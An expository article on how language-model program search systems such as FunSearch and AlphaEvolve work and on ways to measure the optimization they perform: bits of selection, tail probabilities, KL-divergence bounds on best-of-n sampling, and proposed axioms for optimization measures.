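# Measuring optimization in language-model program search: bits of selection, the model's share, and recovery from disturbance

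## How a language model and an evaluator search for programs

Language-model program search is a method for finding computer programs that score well on a task. A pretrained language model writes candidate programs, fixed code runs and scores each one, and the better candidates go into the model's prompt for the next attempt. Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch (December 2023) and AlphaEvolve (May 2025), made the method well known. Both produced mathematical constructions better than any in the literature at the time.

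We cannot tell from a record-setting program alone how it came about. The search may have done a lot of optimization, or only a little if the model was likely to write such a program anyway. The result may be due to the model, which had learned from a vast amount of human code before the search began, or to the repeated scoring and selection. The run may have been lucky, or the system may reach the same outcome despite almost any disturbance along the way.

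### One cycle, with 26 circles

One example is circle packing, where the task is to place 26 circles of any size in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best published sum was 2.634 until *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) raised it to 2.6358. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) later reached 2.63598 with an open-source system of the same kind.

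In this example, a program is Python code that outputs the centers and radii of 26 circles. Its score is the sum of the radii, provided the arrangement is legal. One program might place 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid that spans the square, so their radii sum to 2.5. A 26th circle with a radius of about 0.0414 fits in the gap between four neighbors, which raises the score to about 2.5414. This score is an illustrative calculation, not a result from a published run. If the system then picks this program from its store and has the model modify it, the grid program is the parent and the modified version is its child.

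A person has to supply the scoring code and a starting program. The starting program can be poor. The one Wang and colleagues used for the circles scored 0.9598. Good scoring rules take more work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led the system to valid solutions. People therefore do some of the steering behind a finished result, either before the run starts or between runs.

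In each cycle of a run, the system draws a parent program from the archive, the stored set of earlier programs and their scores. It usually also draws one or more other programs as inspiration. It then builds a prompt containing a description of the task, the chosen programs with their scores, and instructions on how to write down a change. For the circles, the prompt might include the grid program, which scored 2.5414, and an older attempt that scored 2.31.

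The proposer, the pretrained language model, responds with code. AlphaEvolve normally prompts it for edits rather than a full rewrite. Each edit consists of a passage to find in the parent and its replacement. Applying the edits produces the child, which might shift alternate rows so that the circles nest more closely, or pass the grid positions to a numerical optimizer as a first guess.

Next the evaluator, the fixed scoring code, runs the child program and returns a number. FunSearch discards broken programs. Wang and colleagues instead gave them small negative scores: −0.1 for an illegal arrangement (such as one with overlapping circles), −0.2 for code that crashes or runs out of time, and lower scores still for a response that contains no usable change. When checking for overlap, their evaluator tolerates errors of up to one millionth, whereas AlphaEvolve's tolerates none. They treat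 the strict version as a separate problem, for which they shrank their circles slightly.

In the last step, selection, the system applies rules to the scores to determine whether the child enters the archive, how likely it is to become a parent, and which program the user receives at the end. The system then draws new parents for the next round. The search loop is this repeated cycle of proposing, evaluating and selecting programs.

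The program under evaluation may itself be a search procedure, which complicates any attempt to assign credit. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve this way whenever they wanted a good construction and did not care whether the code was readable. Each program had a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and was scored by the best construction it found. A single slow call to the language model could thus start a computation that quickly tests millions of candidate constructions. Part of the optimization then happens inside the program while the evaluator runs it, rather than in the proposer or the selection step.

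Georgiev and colleagues give another reason to search over programs rather than directly over circle positions. They argue that many good mathematical objects have short descriptions in code, while countless mediocre ones that no small change would improve may not. Searching over programs therefore favors structured objects even before the evaluator scores any candidates.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

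FunSearch is the simpler design. It pairs an evaluator with a frozen language model, one whose weights don't change during the search (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with extra training on code. The user writes a program skeleton, and the search changes only one function inside it, such as the rule that decides which element to add next to a set. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third version for the model to complete. The archive is divided into separate populations called islands. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island. The published results took on the order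 of a million samples from the model.

The draw of parents in FunSearch is random but weighted. Within an island, the system groups programs with identical scores on every test input into clusters, and cluster *i*, with score $s_i$, has the probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

of supplying the next one. The number *T*, the temperature, sets how strict the choice is. A cluster whose score exceeds another's by exactly *T* is about 2.7 times as likely to come up, and a lead of 3*T* makes it about 20 times as likely. FunSearch lowers the temperature step by step as an island fills, then resets it, so that lenient and strict phases alternate. Inside a cluster, shorter programs have better odds.

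AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's loop but expands nearly every part of it. It changes whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch changed at most ten to twenty lines of Python. In the version Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 14 May 2025, the fast Gemini Flash proposes many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro occasionally proposes better ones. Prompts can include research papers, the outputs of earlier programs, and instructions that the model wrote for itself. Because an evaluation may take hours, AlphaEvolve can test programs in stages and drop weak candidates early. The archive combines islands with an idea from the MAP-Elites algorithm, which sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. An unusual program can therefore survive even when programs of another type score higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to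 Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) states that only top-ranked correct programs return to the archive. Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of samples suffice where FunSearch needed millions, and that one of the resulting programs, a scheduling rule, recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's data centers.

Several later systems separate these parts less clearly. Wang and colleagues can train their model during the search on the scores its programs receive, so the proposer changes along with the archive. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), the model writes and runs its own experiments on a candidate before submitting it for a score. The proposer therefore tests and rejects some candidates before they reach the evaluator.

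### What the language model replaced

Genetic programming is much older than language models. It keeps a population of programs, changes them by mutation (altering one program) and crossover (recombining two), and retains the offspring that score well. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also vary and select programs, but they use a language model to make the changes.

Genetic programming changes code by picking at random from a list of allowed operations, without regard to what the code computes. In the circle program, an operation might replace the radius 0.1 with 0.7 or swap a plus sign for a minus. Most children produced this way would crash or produce overlapping circles. Somebody also has to write the list, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues point out that a good one is hard to design and specific to the problem. A language model needs no such list. Georgiev and colleagues describe its edits as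 changes that respect the syntax and follow the logic of the parent, "not random character flips." A model trained on geometry code can propose a hexagonal layout in a single edit.

This difference is why people dispute how much credit the model deserves. In a genetic-programming run, knowledge about which programs are good comes from the scores and from the human choice of operations. A language model's weights are a third source, and nobody has a detailed account of what they contribute. Romera-Paredes and colleagues rated their model's contribution rather low, regarding it as "a source of diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas", and larger models did not improve FunSearch. AlphaEvolve, however, did better as its models improved, which suggests that the method alone does not determine the model's share.

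### Two measures of optimization

The score is a poor measure of how much optimization occurred. The starting program scores 0.9598 and AlphaEvolve's result, to four places, is 2.6359, a gain of about 1.676. The grid with one extra circle achieves 94% of that gain, and a person can find it by hand with some patience. The improvement over the old record, from 2.634 to 2.6359, is only about a tenth of one percent of the gain, but nobody had achieved it before. Wang and colleagues likewise observe of their own results that small gains are hard to make near the best-known value. A useful measure should account for the difficulty of these small gains, as improbability does.

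To say how improbable a program is, we need a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible program so that the probabilities add up to one. A language model with a fixed prompt defines such a distribution. It writes code one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment at random according to learned weights, so some programs come up often and most almost never.

Improbability is measured in bits. One bit corresponds to a chance of 1/2, such as a fair coin landing heads. Ten heads in a row have a chance of 1/1024, or ten bits, because 1024 is 2 to the tenth power. In general, an event with chance *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, where log₂ of a number is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number. A one-in-a-million event carries just under 20 bits. Bits are convenient because they add when the chances of independent events multiply. For example, two independent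 events with chances of 1/8 and 1/4 carry three and two bits, and the chance of both occurring is 1/32, or five bits.

The number of bits assigned to a piece of code depends on the base distribution, the distribution that stands for "no optimization", so a bit count is meaningless unless the base distribution is specified. For example, someone hitting keys at random on a keyboard with 95 characters would type a particular twenty-character line with probability 95⁻²⁰, which is about 131 bits. A language model trained on thousands of similar lines might write it one time in eight (an invented figure), which is 3 bits.

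We can use these terms to define two measures of optimization. Optimization power is how improbable it is, in bits, that a program drawn from the base distribution is at least as good as the one the search returned. Robustness is the range of starting points and disturbances from which the search loop still reaches its target.

Optimization power and robustness can differ for the same search because optimization power depends on the result and the base distribution, while robustness depends on how the search behaves across many runs. FunSearch's best-known discovery is a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors sum to zero modulo 3. A program that produces the 512-vector set must be very improbable under random typing. Yet only four of 140 runs found a set of that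 size, so the search missed this target 97% of the time even without any disturbance. On a related problem, finding a full-size admissible set, 60% of the runs succeeded.

The disagreement can also go the other way. If the target for the circles were only 2.5, a capable model would presumably write a suitable grid within a few attempts, from almost any starting program and even after someone deleted the archive. The loop would be very robust for that target, but the result would carry only a few bits relative to the model's own distribution.

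## Counting bits of optimization for a program

In two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, set out the usual way to count optimization in bits. The count needs a preference ordering, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. The tail probability is the total weight of the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, divided by the total weight of all outcomes. The optimization power is the negative base-two logarithm of the tail probability.

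For programs, the evaluator's score supplies the ordering and the base distribution supplies the weights. If the search returns a program *x* with score *s(x)*, and *p(y)* is the base probability of program *y*, then

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y:\ s(y)\,\ge\, s(x)} p(y).$$

If a search returns the second best of eight equally likely programs, with no ties, the sum includes two programs, the best and the one returned, so the tail probability is 1/4 and the count is 2 bits. The base distribution should also include programs that crash, ranked at the bottom. If nine in ten draws crash, leaving them out lowers every count by 3.3 bits.

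The sum covers every program that does at least as well as the one the search returned. Counting only the returned program can give a much larger number of bits. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, worked with Avida, a simulated computer whose programs are strings of 26 possible instructions and can copy themselves. The chance of randomly drawing one particular hand-written self-copying program of 15 instructions is about 6 × 10⁻²², or 70.5 bits. But when they tested a billion random programs of the same length, 58 could copy themselves, which comes to only 24 bits, so most of the 70.5 bits describe details that copying does not require.

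Biology has the same measure, called "functional information". Adami and LaBar point out that their formula is identical to one that Jack Szostak proposed for biomolecules, based on the share of all sequences that perform a given function. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) proposes a law of nature that functional information increases whenever a system is under selection for a function.

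Yudkowsky also treats the number of bits as a measure of surprise, and so as evidence that an optimizer was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If any working optimizer would reach at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. The bits measure how rarely the base distribution produces a result this good, not the probability that a search loop was responsible.

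### One program, three base distributions

The 25-circle grid with one extra circle in a gap, which scores 2.5414, fits in a single line of Python that prints two coordinates and a radius for each circle:

`print([(i%5/5+.1,i//5/5+.1,.1)for i in range(25)]+[(.2,.2,.0414)])`

The baseline is a random string of, say, 1,000 characters drawn from a keyboard of 95. A string scores 2.5414 if it begins with these 66 characters followed by a # sign, because Python ignores whatever comes after the #. This fixes 67 characters at 6.57 bits each, or 440 bits. The small circle fits in any of 16 gaps, so at least 16 such openings work, which reduces the count by 4 bits to 436. The 436 bits are an upper limit, since many other strings must score at least as well.

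Now suppose the base distribution is random valid programs, each built by a generator that chooses, step by step, among the constructions Python's grammar allows. If the line takes 40 choices with eight equally likely options at each (both numbers are invented), that makes 120 bits, or 116 after the same allowance for the 16 gaps. The other 320 bits in the first count came from selecting for valid syntax.

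Finally, one can use the proposer itself, prompted with a description of the task but no earlier programs or scores. If one response in 64 scored at least 2.5414 (again an invented rate), the count would be 6 bits.

The same program with the same score counts as 436, 116 or 6 bits of optimization, depending on the starting distribution. A count from random characters includes the bits needed to get Python's grammar right, while a count from the model's own distribution excludes the grammar, the geometry and everything else the model learned in training.

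Adami and LaBar measured this effect in Avida. They tallied how often each instruction appeared in their 58 self-copying programs, then drew another billion programs with those frequencies. This time 14,495 could copy themselves, so the bit count fell from 24 to 16. Instruction frequencies alone removed 8 bits, and a language model has also learned a great deal about instruction order.

The bit count also depends on program length. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports a test of all 209 billion Avida programs of length 8, of which 914 copy themselves, or 27.8 bits. For length 9, *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) gives 36,171 out of 5.43 trillion, or 27.2 bits. Adami and LaBar's samples put length 30 at 23.2 bits. The count falls because a longer program has more places where the working part can sit. At length 100 it rises to about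 24 bits, perhaps because long programs more often contain an instruction that ruins the copying.

Yudkowsky wanted to use the probabilities that would hold "in the absence of optimization", but in most settings nobody knows them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay by MacDermott and a co-author, writes the measure with an explicit default distribution. A commenter on the essay replied that finding this distribution is "the entire problem". For example, a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default distribution that reflects this already contains most of what the measure was supposed to explain.

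It is easier to define a baseline for program search than for most cases, because an experimenter can switch off the loop and sample from the model alone. The phrase "absence of optimization" still doesn't fit this baseline well, since training the model was itself optimization. The experimenter also has to state the model version, the exact prompt, the length limit and the sampling temperature, which sets how strongly the model favors likely code. If the prompt already contains the grid program, for example, matching its score counts as almost zero bits.

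### Effort, difficulty and rank

The formula doesn't count how many programs the search tried. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if the measure ignores evaluations, time and hardware, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. Yudkowsky's essay addresses this by measuring optimization power as before, then dividing by the resources used.

Dividing the bits gained by the number of draws doesn't work well for program search. Best-of-n sampling from the base distribution gains roughly log₂ *n* bits, so 1,000 draws yield about 10 bits and a million yield about 20. The bits per draw fall by a factor of 500 even though the procedure is the same. It seems fairer to give each method the same budget and compare the bits they reach.

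In the comments on his post *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong argued that the count already includes resources, because a system with too little time or memory produces nothing and scores zero. A critic replied that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then get a different score from ten years of it, so the score can't belong to the algorithm. Armstrong answered that it belongs to the whole system, including code, hardware and available power. A bit count for a search loop therefore describes a run with a stated budget, rather than AlphaEvolve in general.

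An improbable result is also not necessarily difficult to find. Another commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values that make a logical formula true. We can choose a problem of each kind so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which gives them equal bits. But subtraction is easy, and nobody knows a fast general method for satisfiability.

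A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a similar example. Of the 2 to the ten-millionth power strings of ten million binary digits, only two have all their digits the same, so producing one of them counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Producing a string that encodes a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because there are many pleasant songs. Yet a few lines of code can print the identical digits. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who can see the shortcut. A searcher that tries random strings against a tester it cannot look inside is less likely to hit identical digits than a pleasant song.

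Much of this oddity disappears when the base distribution covers programs instead of their outputs. Short random programs that print one symbol repeatedly are fairly common, so the identical digits count for few bits. Georgiev and colleagues rely on the same fact when they search for code rather than for circle positions. Because the base distributions differ, a count over circle positions and a count over programs are different quantities, even for the same arrangement and score.

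The objection most relevant to record-setting programs is that the bit count depends on how solutions rank, not on how much better one is than another. Armstrong observed that a solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find and only slightly better. A solution can also be much better and only slightly harder to find. If one draw in 1,024 reaches a given score, the count is 10 bits, whether that score beats the typical draw by a millionth or by a factor of two. One reply to Armstrong called this a merit, because when a much rarer solution is barely better, the problem allows little improvement in that direction. This describes circle packing near 2.636 quite well, but it is less useful for judging whether the search was worth its cost.

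Ranks also cannot be averaged. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) notes that an ordering alone identifies only quantiles of several results, such as the median. The base distribution turns ranks into bits, which can be averaged. MacDermott and his co-author accordingly define the optimization power of an action as the average over its possible outcomes. For FunSearch's cap sets, this average would include the 136 runs out of 140 that missed the 512-vector set, whereas a count for the published set alone describes only the four luckiest runs.

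### Counting the size of the gain

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines two ways to make the count reflect the size of a gain. One measures every score as its distance above the worst possible outcome, then computes the share of the default average that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome never occurs. In circle packing, the worst outcome could be a crash, whose penalty somebody chooses. If the penalty were minus one million, all legal programs would lie almost equally far above the worst case, and the differences between their scores would hardly affect the result.

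John Wentworth's alternative converts a utility function *u* (a number for how good each outcome is) into a probability distribution proportional to 2 to the power *u*. Maximizing average utility is then the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for that distribution. But one extra unit of utility always equals one extra bit, so packing the circles into a square ten units wide would give ten times as many bits for the same arrangement.

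MacDermott and his co-author then wrote down what a good measure should satisfy. They compared two distributions: the default *p* and the distribution *q* that results from acting. For program search, *p* could be what the proposer writes when given only the task, and *q* what the loop returns over many runs. They listed six formal conditions:

1. Continuity: small changes in *p*, *q* or the utilities change the measure only slightly.
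2. Scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing.
3. Translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
4. Zero point: if *q* has the same average utility as *p*, the measure is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: a higher average utility always gives a higher value.
6. Convex-linearity: for a mixture of two distributions, the measure is the matching weighted average of their separate values.

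A seventh, informal condition was that the measure be "interesting and not weird", meaning that it should offer insights that plain utility does not.

Their Proposition 1 shows how little room the six conditions leave. Convex-linearity means that the measure has to be an average, under *q*, of some number attached to each outcome. Strict monotonicity means that these numbers must rank all distributions exactly as average utility does. A standard theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are the original utilities, up to a positive scale factor and a shift. The zero-point condition fixes the shift. What remains is average utility on a new scale, for example

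$$\mathrm{OP} = \frac{E_q[u]-E_p[u]}{u(x_1)-u(x_2)},$$

where *E* stands for the average under the distribution in its subscript, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two fixed reference outcomes, the first better than the second.

If the model alone averaged 2.30 on the circles and the loop averaged 2.62 (both invented figures), with the old record of 2.634 and the starting score of 0.9598 as reference points, the measure would be 0.32 divided by 1.674, or about 0.19. This is again just the gain in score, rescaled, and it makes the last thousandths before a record look negligible. The proposition allows scale factors that depend on *p* in less obvious ways, so it doesn't strictly prove that every such measure is uninteresting. MacDermott and his co-author called it moderately strong evidence and considered which condition to give up.

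Yudkowsky's measure satisfies scaling, translation and convex-linearity but fails the other three conditions. Suppose three programs score 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. One loop always returns the middle program, for an average score of 3 and log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 bits. Another returns the best program half the time and the worst the other half, for an average score of 2 but 0.79 bits. Strict monotonicity forbids giving more bits to the loop with the lower average score. But a mathematician who runs the loop many times and keeps only the best result would probably prefer the second loop, so the condition seems wrong for that purpose. The failure of continuity is harder to defend. If a fifth of the model's responses are the plain grid program, the tail includes all of them for a result that equals the grid's score but none of them for a result slightly above it.

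Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping convex-linearity instead. His measure uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two distributions:

$$D(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}.$$

For each outcome, the logarithm gives the number of bits by which *p* makes it more likely than *r* does, and the sum averages this over draws from *p*. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and swapping them generally changes its value. Garrabrant takes the smallest value of *D(p‖r)* over all distributions *r* whose average utility is at least that of *q*. This is the smallest disturbance of the default that would have done as well as *q*. A loop that made the model write all its comments in French would disturb the default a lot without adding to the measure. If *q* is worse than the default, the measure is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance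 of *q* that would restore the default's average utility.

Suppose a program has utility 1 if it reaches the target set and 0 otherwise, and the model alone succeeds 1% of the time. A loop that succeeds half the time scores 0.92 bits on Garrabrant's measure and 3.3 on the average version of Yudkowsky's. If the loop always succeeds, it scores log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits on Yudkowsky's measure but infinitely many on Garrabrant's, because *r* must then assign zero probability to failures, which the default produces 99% of the time. Swapping the two distributions in Garrabrant's divergence gives 6.6 bits again, so their order matters a good deal for a reliable loop.

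Giving up convex-linearity also has a drawback. Garrabrant's measure assigns a number to a distribution of outcomes but not to a single outcome, so someone with one record-breaking program and no record of the other runs could not compute it.

MacDermott and his co-author left open how a measure should behave over a sequence of optimization events. It would be natural to require that the bits from *p*₁ to *p*₃ equal the bits from *p*₁ to *p*₂ plus those from *p*₂ to *p*₃. A search loop is exactly such a sequence, with one improvement after another. For Yudkowsky's count, the rules of probability give one case where the sum works. If *a* is a lower score than *b*, then

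$$P(s\ge b)=P(s\ge a)\times P(s\ge b \mid s\ge a),$$

where the last factor is the chance of reaching *b* among draws that already reach *a*. The bits add if the second stage draws from the base distribution restricted to programs that score at least *a*. But a language model that has just read a program scoring *a* doesn't draw from that distribution. It writes variations on what it read. The bits for successive improvements in a run therefore need not add up to the bits of the final program.

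### Tail probabilities too small to sample

The direct way to estimate a tail probability is to draw programs from the base distribution and count how many do well enough. A few hits are enough for a decent estimate. Adami and LaBar found six self-copying programs in a billion of length 8, which gives 27.3 bits. A later test of every program of that length gave 27.8 bits.

Sampling still gives a lower bound on the bits when there are no hits. If *n* draws all miss, the tail probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Adami and LaBar drew a billion random seven-letter strings and never got the word "origins". That implies at least 28 bits, and the true value is 7 × log₂ 26, or 32.9. A million calls to a language model without a hit would imply at least 18 bits.

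Importance sampling can measure rarer outcomes. The experimenter draws from a distribution in which hits are more common and weights each hit by its base probability divided by its probability under the distribution used. Adami and LaBar's "biased typewriter", for example, draws letters at the frequencies of English text, and it produced "origins" twice in a billion strings. Their approximate formula gives 1.53 occurrences per billion strings for the biased typewriter and 0.12 for a uniform one, so each biased hit has a weight of about 0.08. Two hits at that weight imply about 32.5 bits, close to the exact 32.9, though an estimate from two hits depends partly on luck.

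The same method would work for a language model whose software exposes the probability of each fragment it writes. An experimenter could add hints to the prompt, collect good programs, and compute how likely the model was to write each one without the hints. If the hints steer the model away from other good programs, the estimate misses part of the tail and the bit count comes out too high. In Avida, a search biased to omit the instruction for splitting off the finished copy would never find a self-copying program, however many exist. A search with a mismatched bias also finds fewer hits. For programs of length 8, instruction frequencies taken from length-15 programs produced 16 hits per 100 million, compared with 230 for frequencies taken from length-8 programs.

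Another method, splitting, uses the product rule for *a* and *b* repeatedly. The experimenter sets a series of increasing score thresholds and estimates the chance of passing each one among programs that passed the one before. If that chance is one in 32 at each of six thresholds, the total is 30 bits. A few thousand draws per threshold would be enough to estimate this, while direct sampling would need billions. The draws at each stage have to come from the base distribution restricted to programs above the last threshold. For random strings, an algorithm can produce such draws by making small random changes and accepting them under suitable rules. The children in an AlphaEvolve run aren't drawn from this restricted distribution, so the experimenter can't use the product of the success rates in the run's log as the estimate.

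Fitting a curve to ordinary scores and extending it is an unreliable way to estimate the chance of a much higher score. Suppose that out of 10,000 responses to the circle task, 1,000 score above 2.3, 100 above 2.4 and 10 above 2.5 (invented numbers). Each additional 0.1 divides the chance by ten. Extended to AlphaEvolve's 2.6359, this trend gives a chance of about one in 23,000, or 14.5 bits. It also gives a score of 2.9 a chance of one in ten million. But 26 circles whose radii sum to 2.9 have a combined area of at least 1.016, which is more than the square's. The true chance is therefore zero, so the chance must fall faster than the trend at some point, and we can't tell where from scores below 2.5. The estimate of 14.5 bits could be much too low for this reason, or too high because a curve fitted to scores from grid-like programs doesn't account for a rare response that calls a numerical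 optimizer.

Avida's researchers encountered errors of this kind and could check them. From the sample of length-30 programs, Adami and LaBar calculated that copying requires only about five instructions' worth of information, which suggested that programs of length 5 or 6 might be able to copy themselves. They tested all 321 million programs of those lengths and found none that could, and *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* reports that none of the 8 billion programs of length 7 can either. Their formula for the biased draws predicted 81 times as many hits as uniform draws, but the measured factor was 250, an error of 1.6 bits. The prediction for length 8, where there were actually six hits, had been off by less than half a bit.

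## How many bits the selection step can supply

When the proposer is the base distribution, all the measured bits come from the selection step. The simplest case is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model answers the same prompt *n* times and the system keeps the best program. If no two programs tie, the expected number of bits depends only on *n*, not on the task, model or evaluator.

### The best of n draws

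The tail probability of a single random draw is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because one draw in ten lands in the top tenth, one in a hundred in the top hundredth, and so on. The winner is the program with the smallest tail probability among the *n* drawn.

To find the winner's average optimization power, it is easiest to start with natural logarithms, which give an answer in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The negative natural logarithm of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. So does the lifetime of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment, however old it is. The winner's power therefore behaves like the lifetime of the last surviving bulb out of *n*. On average the first bulb fails after a time of 1/*n*. The others are still as good as new, so the next failure takes another 1/(*n* − 1), and so on until the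 last bulb, which adds 1. The sum of these waiting times is the harmonic number *H*ₙ, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

$$E[\mathrm{OP}] = \frac{H_n}{\ln 2}, \qquad H_n = 1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n.$$

For 1,000 draws this gives 10.8 bits, and each doubling of *n* adds about one more. Nine in ten best-of-1,000 runs end between 8.4 and 14.3 bits, so luck alone can explain a 14-bit result from 1,000 draws.

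With *n* = 1 the formula gives 1.44 bits, although nothing has been selected. Half of all random draws land in the top half and so carry at least one bit, a quarter carry at least two, an eighth carry at least three, and the average over all draws is 1.44. We should therefore expect a count of one or two bits for a single program even without selection.

The KL divergence avoids this problem, since it is zero when there is no selection. The best of *n* draws falls below a given quantile *v* only if all *n* draws do, which has probability *vⁿ*. The winner's density at *v* is then *nvⁿ⁻¹*, compared with 1 for an ordinary draw, and the divergence is

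$$D = \int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n v^{n-1}\right)dv = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}\ \text{nats}.$$

For 1,000 draws this comes to 5.91 nats, or 8.5 bits.

The expected optimization power is above log₂ 1,000, which is 9.97 bits, and the divergence is below it. The winner's tail probability averages about one in 1,000, but a lucky winner adds more bits than an unlucky one takes away, which raises the expected power to 10.8 bits. The divergence is lower because in 37% of runs, none of the 1,000 draws is a program from the top thousandth.

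We can see this by comparing it with a system that keeps drawing until a program passes a fixed threshold. If one draw in 1,000 passes, this system also needs 1,000 draws on average, but everything it returns is in the top thousandth. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this system's divergence is exactly the logarithm of one over the passing rate, here 9.97 bits. Its expected power is 11.4 bits, which is higher than its divergence by 1.44 bits, the same amount that an unselected draw receives.

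Their analysis also gives a simple way to estimate the negative logarithm of a tail probability. An experimenter samples the model until a program passes the threshold, on draw number *M*, and takes the harmonic number *H*ₘ₋₁ as the estimate in nats. This estimate is correct on average. It is 6.8 bits if the first success comes on draw 64, and zero if it comes on the first draw.

The divergence also limits how much selection can raise the score. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the average gain is at most σ√(2*D*), with *D* in nats, if the scores' tails under the base distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This limit holds whatever method produced the new distribution. It is 3.4 standard deviations for the best of 1,000 draws and only 5.1 for the best of a million.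 If a proposer occasionally writes something far better than usual, such as a program that calls a numerical optimizer, its scores have heavier tails and the gain could be larger.

These formulas become upper limits when scores tie. Many papers had treated ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* as the exact divergence until Beirami and colleagues showed that the true value can be far lower. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which takes one bit, but the formula gives 8.5 bits for *n* = 1,000. They found a milder overestimate in a real model, Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, the formula was already too high at about 20 samples.

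Mroueh traces the gap to the data-processing inequality, which states that the divergence between two distributions cannot grow when both go through the same processing. Converting a fine ranking into coarse scores is one such process. In program search, if one in five responses to a prompt is a grid program that ties for the best score the model can reach from that prompt, selection can supply at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, however many responses are sampled.

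### Selection in every generation

A search loop divides its evaluations among several prompts. Suppose it makes the same 1,000 evaluations over 100 generations. In each generation the proposer writes ten children of the current program, and the best child becomes the next parent.

The natural baseline is an unselected lineage. The proposer edits the starting program, then edits the result, and continues for 100 generations with one child each, whatever the scores. Write *P* for the probabilities in this lineage, *Q* for those in the loop, and *x*ₜ for the program in generation *t*. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the divergence between two whole histories into a sum over generations:

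$$D\big(Q(x_1,\dots,x_T)\,\|\,P(x_1,\dots,x_T)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_Q\Big[D\big(Q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})\,\|\,P(x_t\mid x_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

Each term compares the best of ten children with a single child of the same parent, so it is at most ln 10 − 0.9 nats, or 2.02 bits. The user receives only the last program, and discarding the rest of the history is another form of processing, so it can't increase the divergence. The distribution of the final program therefore diverges from that of an unselected lineage by at most 100 × 2.02, or about 202 bits. Beirami and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for a model that writes a response in blocks and keeps the best of *n* candidates for each block.

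The ceiling depends on how the loop divides its 1,000 evaluations:

| Children per generation | Generations | Bits per generation, at most | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.2 | 52 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.02 | 202 |
| 5 | 200 | 1.17 | 234 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.28 | 139 |

The ceiling is highest with five children. A larger group wastes evaluations because bits grow only with the logarithm of group size, while a group of two often contains no good child.

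Other selection rules can't exceed these limits as long as each new parent is one of the *n* independent children. A rule can pick a certain kind of program only when at least one child is of that kind, and choosing the best child already picks a top-ranked program whenever there is one. A rule that sometimes favors an unusual child over a better one supplies fewer bits.

The ceiling also limits how rare a target can be. If the loop reaches the target set in every run, an unselected lineage must reach it with a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰². If the loop succeeds in only half its runs, that probability could be as low as 2⁻⁴⁰⁶. The ceiling does not limit how rare a target a single lucky run can reach.

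The 202 bits and the 8.5 bits from one round have different baselines. The baseline for one round is fresh responses to a single prompt, while the baseline for the lineage is a program after 100 edits without selection. Any improvement the proposer tends to make without selection is therefore already in the lineage's baseline and adds nothing to the divergence, but if its edits tend to damage the program, preventing that damage counts toward the bits from selection.

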